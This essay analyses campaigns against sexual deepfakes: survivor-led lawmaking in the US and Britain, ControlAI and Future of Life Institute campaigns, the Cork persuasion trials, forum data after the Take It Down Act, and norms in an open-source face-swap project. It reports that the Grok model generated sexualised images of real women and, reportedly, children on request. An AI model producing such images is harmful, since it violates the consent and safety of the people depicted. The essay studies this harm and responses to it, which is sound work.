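MADD's history suggests that an organiser should first decide who will speak for the group. Victims and their families are the obvious choice, but publicity can hurt a deepfake victim in ways it could not hurt the dead children whose parents spoke for MADD. LBC reported that a British campaigner who uses the name Jodie still hides her face at public events because she fears that someone will find or remake the images of her. A group can let parents speak, protect people who want to stay anonymous, and avoid relying on a single teenage spokesperson. The documentary *Another Body* gave a victim an AI-generated face so that she could tell her story without being recognised.

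A narrow demand is easier to pass if it is well drafted. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 Elon Musk's AI company sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun such apps and their users, but argues that the law is far too broad and "does not help form those norms." A free speech case also draws attention away from the victims. Even a well-drafted narrow demand leaves some of the problem in place, as happened with alcohol advertising.

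A campaign needs a target that can make the change it asks for. Shaming a website that exists to publish abuse is probably useless, but the site depends on search engines, payment firms and internet providers, which have reputations to protect. In 2026 UltraViolet, the American women's group behind *Reclaim the Domain*, asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores, arguing that their rules already forbid apps that promote pornography. It is easier to ask a company to apply an existing policy than to adopt a new one.

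The remaining choice is how to fund the organisation. Government grants got MADD started, but they can come with conditions, and in 2012 Congress tightened the limits on public policy work by federally funded coalitions against drug and alcohol abuse. A group that takes money from AI companies would have trouble convincing people that its demands were its own. An advocacy organisation also needs work to do when its issue is out of the news. The National Academies credit MADD's survival as a large organisation mainly to its services for victims. Britain already has a helpline for people whose intimate images have been shared, and a new campaign there might do better to work with it than to compete.

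### Survivors and their families

The campaign for the American Take It Down Act closely followed MADD's pattern. In October 2023 Elliston Berry, 14, of Texas, and Francesca Mani, 15, of New Jersey, learned that classmates had used AI to make nude pictures of them and other girls. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) reports that schools and platforms ignored their complaints or responded with indifference. Berry's mother contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz, which drafted a bill. Both girls testified at a hearing and spent hours talking to congressional staff and reporters.

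They also had luck and powerful allies. An attempt to pass the bill as part of a spending deal failed in December 2024, when Donald Trump and Elon Musk turned against the deal. Cruz then became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025. Melania Trump held a press conference with the girls, and a spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that Melania Trump's support was crucial in getting time for a vote in the House, where the bill passed 409 to 2.

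The families wanted the people responsible punished and a way to get the pictures removed, and the Act provides for both. Like MADD, they did not threaten the main interests of the companies involved. The bill did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from being sued over what users post, and it gave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, called this a key reason technology companies supported it. Snapchat and Meta were among the supporters. Opponents, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that people would misuse the removal process to suppress lawful speech. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, had not passed by March 2026, according to Aikey (2026).

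The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, Newsroom America reported, and the Justice Department seized several sites the following month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). These actions are evidence of enforcement, one of the things critics had doubted, but they don't show that fewer boys make such pictures.

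Jodie began campaigning in Britain after finding that her best friend had posted her photographs on Reddit and asked strangers to turn them into pornography. Rodgers, in *The rise of AI 'porn'*, reports that the first police station she visited told her no crime had taken place, and that a court eventually gave the friend a suspended sentence under a communications law. She campaigned with women's groups, a magazine and the law professor Clare McGlynn, and Baroness Owen introduced a bill in the House of Lords. The government at first offered a narrower offence that required proof of particular motives. *Victory for Consent-Based Deepfake Abuse Law* (McGlynn, 2025) reports that, after a debate in the Lords, the government agreed to an offence based on lack of consent.

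The offence of making or requesting a sexual deepfake came into force on 6 February 2026. *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (End Violence Against Women Coalition, 2026) criticises ministers for not acting in 2025 and for moving only after a scandal in which Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images. The campaigners still want quick removal orders, easier civil claims, binding rules for platforms and an effective ban on nudification tools. On the day the law took effect, they delivered a petition with 73,000 signatures asking for tougher regulation of technology companies.

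It is too early to say whether the offence has changed behaviour. The Revenge Porn Helpline's *Latest news and media about intimate image abuse* records that the helpline handled more cases in 2025 than ever before, but that was before the law took effect. The increase may also reflect more victims hearing of the helpline.

My Image My Choice, a coalition of survivors and advocates that the film-maker Sophie Compton created alongside *Another Body*, targeted companies as well as legislators. Its petition, *#BlockMrDeepfakes and the 9500+ websites dedicated to image-based sexual abuse*, received 58,023 signatures. It asked Google, Verizon and Visa to block sites such as MrDeepfakes, which had over 14 million visits a month.

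Google partly did what the coalition wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech May Finally Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously* reports that the company changed how victims request removal and pushed sites with sexual deepfakes further down its search results. According to SWGfL, the British charity that runs the helpline, Google said these changes cut exposure to explicit images by over 70% in searches for such material that included a person's name. This is the closest any of these campaigns has come to a measured change, but the figure is Google's own, it covers what searchers saw, not what people made, and Google was under pressure from many directions. The Fuller Project reported that a Danish group, Digitalt Ansvar, later found that Google had failed to keep a separate promise to remove or bury links to nudifying sites.

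MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, saying that a service provider had withdrawn. The coalition had argued for two years that infrastructure companies could do this, but nobody has shown that its campaign influenced the provider. The closure removed a large community, but SWGfL considers the technology more widespread and normalised than ever, so the means to replace that community remain.

### Campaigns against the whole supply chain

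ControlAI, a non-profit group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, ran a deepfakes campaign from December 2023 to June 2024. Its *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) set out much broader demands than the survivors'. Making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime, victims could sue, and companies that develop or provide AI systems would be liable unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes. Developers would have to make their models unable to produce sexual deepfakes or fraudulent content, and show that users could not easily get round the safeguards. That last condition would be very hard to meet for an open-weight model.

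ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists the group's achievements, which include endorsements from 64 legislators in Britain's parliaments and assemblies, a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament, and draft bills for Britain and the United States, but no law. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names Baroness Owen as a supporter. She later led the fight to make creating sexual deepfakes a crime in Britain, so the campaign may have helped bring about that offence. Parliament adopted this part of the campaign's demand, which survivors shared, but left out liability for developers. There is no sign that the campaign changed what any developer or user did.

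The Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, began its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024. ControlAI was a partner, and each group describes itself as the leader. The Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists a varied coalition that included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and student activists. Its best-known speakers included the actor Ashley Judd and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Institute also proposed detailed changes to bills in Congress, and its main aim was to hold the developers of models that enable deepfakes accountable.

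Congress has not done that. The Take It Down Act covers people who publish images and platforms that host them. In May 2026 senators introduced a revised NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI copies and could bring new obligations for AI platforms, according to Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Institute had proposed amendments to an earlier version, but the bill is not yet law. The politics are also unfavourable. MADD asked for things that the White House of its day already liked, whereas the American government has been promoting open-weight models, and the Council on Foreign Relations criticises it for not guarding against their risks.

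Lawmakers have gone further against services built for abuse. California's AB 621 targets companies that provide services to nudifying sites, Scientific American reports. The European Union's ban on AI nudification apps began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). During negotiations, AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* supported the ban but asked for safeguards that would not hinder open-source developers, and wanted it to target services that make abuse easier, not every image generator. Few people defend companies that sell nudification, but liability for general-purpose models would worry thousands of developers who have done nothing wrong.

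### Harms with no victims to speak for them

A group that wants to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack has no victim like Elliston Berry to bring before a committee. If victims are what moves legislators, campaigns against rare or future harms are at a serious disadvantage. The record so far seems to fit, since survivors obtained laws while ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute obtained endorsements.

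However, the survivors also asked for less. Their successful demands applied to individual offenders and, in the American case, to platforms that had agreed to them. The British survivors have also asked for binding rules on technology companies, and they too are still waiting. RID's experience also suggests that the demand matters, because it had a sympathetic cause and still lost ground by taking on advertisers. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the demand, but an organiser with no victims to speak for the campaign might gain more by narrowing the demand than by searching for a spokesperson.

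Scientists can sometimes make the case for action in place of victims. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relying on measurements and forecasts of skin cancer, though no particular patient could yet blame their cancer on the damage. But relatively few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. There are also few leading AI companies, but many builders modify open-weight models. ControlAI moved on to campaigning about superintelligence in 2025, and now relies on warnings from scientists and the heads of AI companies.

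An advocacy organisation could also work with people already harmed by models whose safeguards were removed. A family whose daughter's abuser used such a model has good reason to support stronger safeguards, which might also make dangerous biological advice harder to get. The organisation has to be honest with these allies about where their goals differ, because a filter for nude images does nothing about pathogens. Survivors may resent a partner that drops their cause for a larger one, and if they felt used, the campaign would lose the legitimacy their support gave it.

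A group can also prepare for an event it hopes will never happen. British ministers had an offence ready when the Grok scandal broke, and public anger made them bring it into force. Draft bills, such as ControlAI's, and a list of committed legislators could be similarly useful after a near miss. This works less well for a weakest-link harm, because the first event that gets everyone's attention may be the catastrophe itself.

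## Persuading users not to make or share sexual deepfakes

The survivors' campaigns changed the law in the United States and Britain. Whether users then behave differently depends partly on what they believe about the pictures. Researchers have studied how to change such beliefs more closely for sexual deepfakes than for any other AI misuse.

### The excuses

Many people who make or share sexual deepfakes regard them as a joke. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey of more than 7,000 adults in three countries. About 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake, and 18% said they had deliberately looked at one.

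University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* sets out six beliefs that excuse the behaviour:

- A deepfake made as a joke does no harm.
- It does harm only if somebody believes it is real.
- Celebrities are acceptable targets because they are public figures.
- Some people deserve it more than others.
- Making one is fine if the law doesn't punish it.
- One that nobody shares online hurts nobody.

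In 1957 the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that many offenders accept the rules they break, but find reasons why a rule doesn't apply to them in a particular case. They called these reasons techniques of neutralisation. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, based on interviews with perpetrators and victims, analyses deepfake abuse in terms of these techniques and the support that men get from male friends. Such excuses are a problem for norm messages, because a boy who hears that 90% of his classmates condemn deepfake abuse may sincerely agree, but think his own joke isn't bad enough to count.

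Victims' accounts contradict the belief that sexual deepfakes are harmless because they are fake. *There is nothing fake about the harm*, published in October 2026, reports damage to victims' wellbeing, reputation, safety and employment. Much of their distress came from having to convince other people that the pictures were not real.

It is harder to show that the excuses cause the behaviour. *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* reports that, among 1,080 people, those who believed the myths more strongly were moderately more likely to have engaged with deepfakes and to intend to do so. In a survey of heterosexual men, *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes* found that beliefs minimising or excusing harm predicted willingness to create deepfake pornography, while victim-blaming and traits such as narcissism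 and psychopathy did not. According to Scimex's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*, one of the researchers, Dr Hollett, finds this promising because attitudes are easier to shift than personality. But people who have already made such a picture have a motive to think it harmless, so they may adopt the excuses afterwards. An experiment that changes the beliefs and then measures the effect is a better test.

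### The Cork trials

Researchers at University College Cork in Ireland designed an experiment around a free online exercise called Deepfakes/Real Harms. The exercise takes about ten minutes and has three short stories, each with the participant as a friend or onlooker.

In the first story, a friend makes a fake video of Laura and Jamie in an intimate scene from a romantic comedy and posts it in a group chat. The video is clearly labelled as a fake, and the participant "likes" it. Laura and Jamie leave the chat, and Jamie says he can't believe how his friends embarrassed him. The participant then writes Jamie an apology of at least 15 words.

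In the second story, a family friend named Doug edits the participant's cousin Zoe into pornographic videos. He says this is no different from a fantasy because he doesn't show them to anyone. Zoe finds out and asks the participant to explain to Doug why she is upset. In the third, the participant forwards a mocking fake video of a celebrity, then sees her crying in an interview and talking about the pornographic fakes people send her.

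Each story ends with a short rebuttal of the excuse and a question inviting the participant to agree. The first two rebuttals also contain injunctive norm messages, such as that most people find it morally wrong to make non-consensual deepfake videos. The second adds a legal warning about a man in Britain who went to prison for making abuse images of children for his own use. The exercise mixes empathy, correction, norms and deterrence, which makes it hard to tell how much the norm messages contribute. The norm messages also refer to "most people", whose views may matter much less to a young man than those of his friends.

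Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake/Real Harms*, tested the exercise in three experiments with 1,628 participants, including groups more likely to offend. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance to make it harder to pick out flattering results later. The exercise lowered belief in the myths and partly reduced people's intentions to watch, share or create sexual deepfakes. The effect on intentions to watch persisted at follow-ups between one week and one month later.

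The abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size. If the three experiments were about equally large and each compared two groups, each could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.24 or more, well above the average for norm messages. An above-average effect is plausible, because writing an apology demands more of people than glancing at a poster, and similar results in three experiments are less likely to be due to chance than a single result.

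Few people intend to make a sexual deepfake, so there is little room for their intentions to fall. This may explain why there was a lasting effect on watching but not on making or sharing. If the survey rates above applied to the Cork participants, about 290 of the 1,628 would have deliberately looked at one and only about 50 would have made, shared or threatened to share one.

Reducing the number of people who look at deepfakes could still help. A boy who makes one to impress his friends gets no reward if they refuse to look. This is probably the strongest argument for an exercise about onlookers, though the trials did not follow groups of friends to see whether it works.

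### From intentions to behaviour

People's stated intentions are weak evidence of how they will behave. After ten minutes of reading about distressed victims, participants know which answers the researchers hope for, and some will give them. This bias is smaller a month later, but the participants who return for a follow-up may be those who took the exercise most seriously.

The participants also chose to take part. The Cork team's high-risk group is men aged 18 to 45 who have watched online pornography, and most such men have probably never made a deepfake. In *Designing Responsibly To Stop Deepfake Abuse Perpetration*, Twomey acknowledges that reaching the people who offend most is an unsolved problem. He suggests copying search engines, which in some countries direct people who search for child abuse material to helplines. A search for a "nudify" app could bring up the Cork exercise in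 the same way.

Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 320 people in a population of 10,000 would make or share a sexual deepfake, and that the exercise persuades a third of those who take it. The number of people it stops is

would-be offenders × share reached × share persuaded.

If only 5% of the 320 take it, the figure is about five people (320 × 0.05 × 0.33). If all of them take it, the figure is over 100. Getting offenders to read the stories would help much more than improving the stories.

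Schools are one place where nearly everyone can be made to take part, but University College Cork's *Our Intervention* reports trials with adults and university students and only plans for one with secondary pupils. Fourteen-year-olds may react differently, especially in a classroom where a boy who laughs at the exercise gets the attention.

### Lessons in schools

American schools were slow to try prevention. Education Week (2024) reported that a third of students in a survey thought their school was good at catching people who shared sexual deepfakes. Among students who had heard of an incident at their school, one in ten said the school never caught the person responsible. One of the researchers said that schools relied on severe discipline and did almost nothing to prevent the pictures or support the victims.

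More teaching material is now available. Elliston Berry, the Texan girl whose case led to the Take It Down Act, helped a cybersecurity company develop an online course for pupils, parents and school staff, according to The Truth International. In Britain, PSHE Association's *New deepfake lessons to help safeguard children against AI-generated sexual imagery* (2026) announced lesson plans supported by the Home Office. The association's *Digital deception* shows that the lessons begin in the last years of primary school with the effects of generative AI, and teach pupils to pause and think critically about situations involving deepfakes. Jess Phillips, then the minister for tackling violence against women and girls, recommended them as a way to help young people who could become victims.

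It is too soon for a trial to have shown whether pupils who take the British lessons make fewer deepfakes. The nearest research is on lessons about real nude pictures. NatCen's *Send Me a Pic?* (2023) is a pilot evaluation of such lessons, and NatCen (2023) then published a plan for a randomised trial. Even a good result from that trial would be only a rough guide, because a pupil who sends a picture to a partner chooses to take part, unlike the victim of a deepfake.

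The older advice to girls, "don't send nudes", does not protect them from deepfakes, because a nudifying app works on an ordinary photograph. NatCen cites a British survey in which 4% of 13-year-olds, 7% of 14-year-olds and 17% of those aged 15 and over had shared a nude picture. The large majority who had not can still be targeted.

The advice may also encourage people to blame victims. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* describes an experiment in which 321 adults read about deepfake victims. They blamed the victim more, and expected less harm, when the offender had used her body instead of her face, particularly if the story called her a sex worker. This suggests that people judge victims by what they imagine the victims did before the offence. A lesson that dwells on girls' pictures could strengthen that habit, but the experiment did not test any school message. Telling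 pupils "don't make it, and don't pass it on" avoids this risk and addresses the people who cause the harm.

### What the laws forbid

The legal backing for these messages differs between countries. The American Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, a non-consensual intimate image, whether real or AI-made (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of learning about it, a duty the FTC has enforced since May 2026. A man like Doug, who makes videos of an adult and keeps them to himself, commits no crime under the Act.

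Making or requesting a sexual deepfake of an adult has been an offence in Britain since February 2026. The law is stricter still for victims under 18, and Our Safer Schools (2026) tells teachers that creating, possessing or sharing a sexualised image of a child is illegal even if AI produced it. A British campaign can therefore truthfully tell users that making the picture is a crime, which answers both the excuse that it is legal and the excuse that they never shared it.

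Removal duties address platforms' well-known failure to act on reports. Twomey notes that sexual deepfakes researchers reported to the social network X as non-consensual were still online three weeks later, whereas X removed those reported as copyright violations within two days. Platforms can also block known images by hashing, which gives each image a digital fingerprint and looks for matches, but this won't stop someone who can generate new pictures of the same victim every day. British platforms also have duties, and in September 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, gave them a few more weeks to introduce protections against the spread of sexual deepfakes and other illegal intimate pictures (Ofcom, 2026).

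The European Union has banned nudification apps. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, so nobody can yet know how well it works.

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received 15 years in prison in September 2026. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some of them real and others made with AI. He had also stalked and threatened women, and posted images on a website devoted to child sexual abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to what an ordinary offender can expect. The two Pennsylvania boys who made 350 images received probation.

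Strahler's punishment was also slow. He was sentenced about 20 months after police first charged him, in January 2025. They released him after that charge, and he went on harassing his victims. Police charged him again in April, more women came forward in June, and the FBI then took over the case.

Offenders often know their victims, which makes the offenders easier to trace. Talker News' *Woman victim of deepfake porn by family member helps change law* (October 2026) reported that a woman's brother-in-law had been sentenced to two years and two months.

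### Whether the American law reduced deepfakes

Forum activity is the best measure so far of how users responded to the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted weekly posts on 4chan and two unnamed pornography sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They studied two events, the House of Representatives' passage of the Act on 28 April 2025 and the closure on 5 May of MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes.

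To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a method called synthetic control. For each site, they combined sections devoted to other kinds of pornography into an artificial comparison:

expected posts in week t = w₁ × (posts in section 1) + w₂ × (posts in section 2) + …

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the formula matched the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April. Any gap between the two after that date is the estimated effect.

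They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted it. The chance that the deepfake section would, by luck, depart from its prediction more than any of 26 others, relative to how well each prediction fitted beforehand, is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

| Site and section | Average gap after the events, posts per week | p |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
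| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The last p-value is the lowest the method could give for 4chan, because there were so few sections to compare. In a sample of 1,000 threads from 4chan's request board, 86% opened with a request for a sexual deepfake, and the posters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

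These figures give no sign that the law discouraged people, but they don't show that it made matters worse either. AI image tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts but not other kinds of pornography, even without the law. Activity on Website A also started to exceed the prediction in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the Act, or reacting to a British deadline for platforms that month. They also can't separate the law's effect from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes, whose users probably moved to other sites.

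The study also ended before there was much enforcement to notice. The platforms' removal duty was still eight months away, and Strahler's sentence was a year away. The study therefore mainly tests whether the announcement of a law, which signalled national disapproval, deterred committed users of deepfake forums. The announcement evidently did not deter them, and these users look to one another for what is acceptable. A teenager who has never visited such a forum might respond differently, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for schools.

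### Grok as a test of the norm

Before 2026, someone who wanted a sexual deepfake usually had to find a specialised app or site, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it elsewhere. Each step took effort and gave the person time to reconsider. In December 2025 Musk's company added image editing to Grok, which was already built into X. Users could then reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and the result appeared in the same public conversation. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the scandal to January 2026, when it became known that Grok would do this with ordinary photos of real people, reportedly including children.

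Governments and regulators reacted within weeks. X warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation, and Britain brought its new offence into force.

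Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and were able to analyse 50,041 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely sexual deepfakes, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The figure is 2.94% without the 57 requests from people who seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves.

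The share varied from day to day but did not die away. About four in five of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. Many targets were not famous, though the AI model that sorted them into celebrities, private individuals and other groups classified them correctly only about half the time.

The definition is broad enough to include changes of outfit, such as the bunny suit of the title. Of the confirmed cases, 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and counting only those would reduce the share to about 1.3%. The study also has no comparable figures from before the scandal, so it can't show whether the sanctions reduced the number of requests. Still, if the outcry had made such requests shameful, thousands of public conversations might have been expected to include almost none.

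Small edits may have given users a new excuse. Someone who asks for a shorter hem, a wet shirt or a different pose can tell himself that he hasn't undressed anybody. The Cork exercise has no story about this, and one would be worth adding.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and 170 of them, about a fifth, accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users made about 310 requests, or 20%. Since the researchers saw only a sample of conversations, some users who appear once probably made other requests. But suspending the nine accounts would have been quicker than persuading hundreds of occasional users, and X could see the account names.

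The episode probably both strengthened and weakened the norm. Ministers, regulators and newspapers condemned the practice, which should have strengthened the belief that other people disapprove. But each of the thousands of public requests showed onlookers that somebody was willing to ask, under a username, in a mainstream app. Cialdini's team warned about this kind of message in the Petrified Forest. Nobody seems to have asked X users before and after January what they thought others did and approved of, so any estimate of the net effect is a guess.

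X may have made its image generation feature look more acceptable by charging for it. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents which argued that moving the feature behind a paid subscription made money from it without dealing with the risk. Parents in Haifa treated a fine for lateness as permission to be late, and subscribers could similarly treat a fee as permission to use what they had paid for. The fee does leave a payment record, which helps if anyone uses it to identify offenders.

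Regulators have responded slowly to the Grok scandal. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Commission's case was also unresolved in December. The Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their own services, but X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Yet Vergnolle reports that users had generated and spread at least 23,000 child abuse images with Grok, and asks whether Europe needs new bans as much as it needs to enforce its existing rules.

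### Compared with drink-driving

The conditions that helped campaigns against drink-driving are only partly present for sexual deepfakes.

| Condition | Drink-driving | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sees the offence | Friends see who has been drinking | Friends see pictures in a group chat, and anyone could see requests to Grok, but not what a user does alone with an app |
| A penalty comes quickly | Officials can suspend a licence within days | A school can act within days; Strahler's case took 20 months |
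| There is an alternative | A taxi or a sober driver | None that produces the same picture |
| People nearby disapprove | Most of the public wanted stricter laws by 1983 | Most adults do; young men are more tolerant, and what boys' friends think is largely unmeasured |
| The message is frequent and backed by enforcement | Months of paid advertising, with breath tests | Usually one exercise or a few lessons |
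| Suppliers carry some responsibility | "Dram shop" laws in some states | Platforms in the US and Britain, nudification tools in the EU |
| Somebody counts the results | Fatal-crash records every year | No regular count |

Public requests to Grok for sexual deepfakes show that visibility doesn't help on its own, because onlookers on X who say nothing make the requests look normal. Some onlookers do act. Twomey describes how Taylor Swift's fans flooded hashtags about her with harmless posts to bury explicit deepfakes. A 14-year-old girl has no fans to do this for her, so a school campaign would have to prepare a few of her classmates to object, report the picture and refuse to pass it on.

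The lack of an alternative to sexual deepfakes matters less for a boy who only wants to make his friends laugh than for a man fixated on one woman. Campaigns are therefore more likely to persuade the boy than the stalker, who needs attention from the police. Quick penalties suit both, and the easiest one for a platform to impose is suspending an account.

The lack of a regular count makes every other question harder to answer, but it may be the easiest gap to close. Schools could ask pupils anonymously each year whether they have seen a sexual deepfake of someone they know. Many could answer yes without confessing to a crime.

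## Persuading open-source developers: project rules and licences

Much of the software used to make sexual deepfakes was first written by volunteers who gave it away. These volunteers often know one another and care about their standing among other programmers, so a norm campaign may be able to influence them. But many of them believe that they cannot control what strangers do with their code, or that it is none of their business.

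For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 members of a project that makes face-swapping software. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and they included programmers, moderators and professional deepfake makers. An anonymous Reddit user had posted the original algorithm, and the project's leaders later rewrote the code and published it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and share a program as long as the versions they publish carry the same terms.

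The researchers chose this project because it had publicly opposed pornographic misuse, so its members were probably more scrupulous than most people who develop such tools. The interviews are also dated, because several members expected the difficulty of making a convincing fake to limit misuse, and a hobbyist can now train a model variant of a real person in about 15 minutes.

### Four defences

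The members usually started from Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. One leader said of misuse that "we can't do anything about that." He was largely right about the law, because the leaders could not add restrictions to the existing code without the consent of every contributor, and many contributors were anonymous. But he had helped to choose the licence, and it binds the leaders less than he suggested. Although they can't forbid a use under the GPL, they don't have to answer questions, welcome every user or accept every piece of code. They could even build in a filter against nudity, as long as users remained free to remove it.

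Self-interest also mattered. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project" because the project would lose free help and ideas.

Another defence was that the software is a neutral tool. If somebody paints something offensive, one contributor argued, nobody blames the people who made the paint. Others compared the program to Photoshop. The comparison is fair to the many users who make satire or film effects, but paint is not mainly known for one kind of abuse. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 count by Henry Ajder and colleagues, in which 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. (That count covers what people posted, so it misses harmless fakes that stayed on someone's computer.)

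The design of a tool also affects who misuses it. One participant said that people who want pornography mostly "just want the end result" and care little about how the software works. He thought built-in restrictions would stop many of them, but not highly skilled programmers. Colleagues who said there was "no point" in restrictions, because someone would remove them, were thinking of those programmers. A restriction that stops only unskilled users is still worth having if most would-be abusers are unskilled.

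Many members also thought that deepfakes were inevitable and that other projects would replace theirs if it closed. One leader said that whoever was behind a probable attempt to influence an election with the software would have found another app. This is a good reason not to expect closing one project to end deepfakes, but a weaker reason to think the project does little harm, because each sexual deepfake adds harm and some people will give up if the next tool is harder to find or use. The same argument also applies to good uses. If the project makes no difference to bad uses because substitutes exist, it makes no difference to good ones either, yet one developer said he aimed to make machine learning as accessible as possible.

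The argument that other developers will continue anyway is stronger now than in 2022, because users have more substitutes and many are easier to use. It can also be self-fulfilling: if every developer accepts it, they will all continue.

A few members went further and argued that more deepfakes would benefit the public by teaching people not to believe what they see. That scepticism might protect voters from a fake speech, but it doesn't help a girl whose classmates share a nude picture of her, because they already know it is fake.

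The most practical defence was the fear of forking, which means copying a project's code and continuing it separately under other rules. One leader predicted that if he built in limits, everyone would move to a fork that had neither his ethical guidelines nor his moderators, so that he would be "shooting yourself in the foot". Whether he was right depends on how many people move. Suppose that N people would misuse the software. After the leaders add a filter, a share f of them move to a fork without one, and the fork's more permissive company multiplies their misuse by m. Of those who stay, a share k can remove the filter themselves. The misuse that remains is

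N × [f × m + (1 − f) × k].

Suppose there are 1,000 would-be abusers, 5% of whom can remove a filter. If 30% move to the fork and behave as before (m = 1), 335 abusers are left. The filter would do more harm than good only if moving more than tripled the misuse by those who move. If 90% move, 905 are left, and an increase of about 11% in the movers' misuse would cancel the benefit.

These numbers are invented, and Widder and colleagues recommend research on how well such restrictions last. But the leader's prediction holds only if nearly everyone leaves. A fork also needs volunteers to maintain it, and the members had said how much their own project depended on free help. People who wanted a more permissive community did not need a fork, because there was already a rival project that linked to a pornography site for technical support.

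### What the project did anyway

Despite these arguments, the leaders posted a statement on the project's GitHub page explaining its legitimate uses and refusing to support non-consensual, illegal or unethical ones. Even discussing pornographic material on the chat server, where more than 500 users were often online at once, meant an immediate ban. Leaders refused technical help to anyone who seemed to want it for such material. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one explained. They often discussed a case in private before banning someone.

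Refusing help is a sensible sanction because it takes volunteers no effort, respects the licence and affects beginners most. A blanket rule also meant the leaders did not have to investigate consent. One of them had no objection to pornography as such, but did not want to work out whether a user was asking about his wife or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter.

Outside pressure had prompted much of this. After the media associated the project with non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub made visitors log in to see it, and Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this. To get the login requirement lifted, he had to adopt a code of conduct, and he also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads. Members also had their own motives, including a belief in consent and concern about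 what their mothers would say. Professionals wanted to rid their craft of its stigma, and some now preferred to call it "synthetic media". Still, reputation seems to have mattered more than guilt to at least one leader, who said he wouldn't feel particularly bad about a misuse but would be bothered if it went viral with the project's name attached.

Google and GitHub could have been more consistent. The rival that linked to a pornography site had apparently escaped the same treatment, which the leaders thought unfair. People who follow a norm only if others do may stop when they see the worst offenders left alone.

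It is hard to tell whether the project's rules reduced misuse. Widder and colleagues write that the efforts had clear effects, but their evidence is only that users took the rules seriously and thought the leaders were doing all they could. Some members thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without consent as long as nobody shared it, the same excuse Doug makes in the Cork exercise. A ban on asking for help also leads people to keep quiet, as one leader recognised: "they're not going to tell us."

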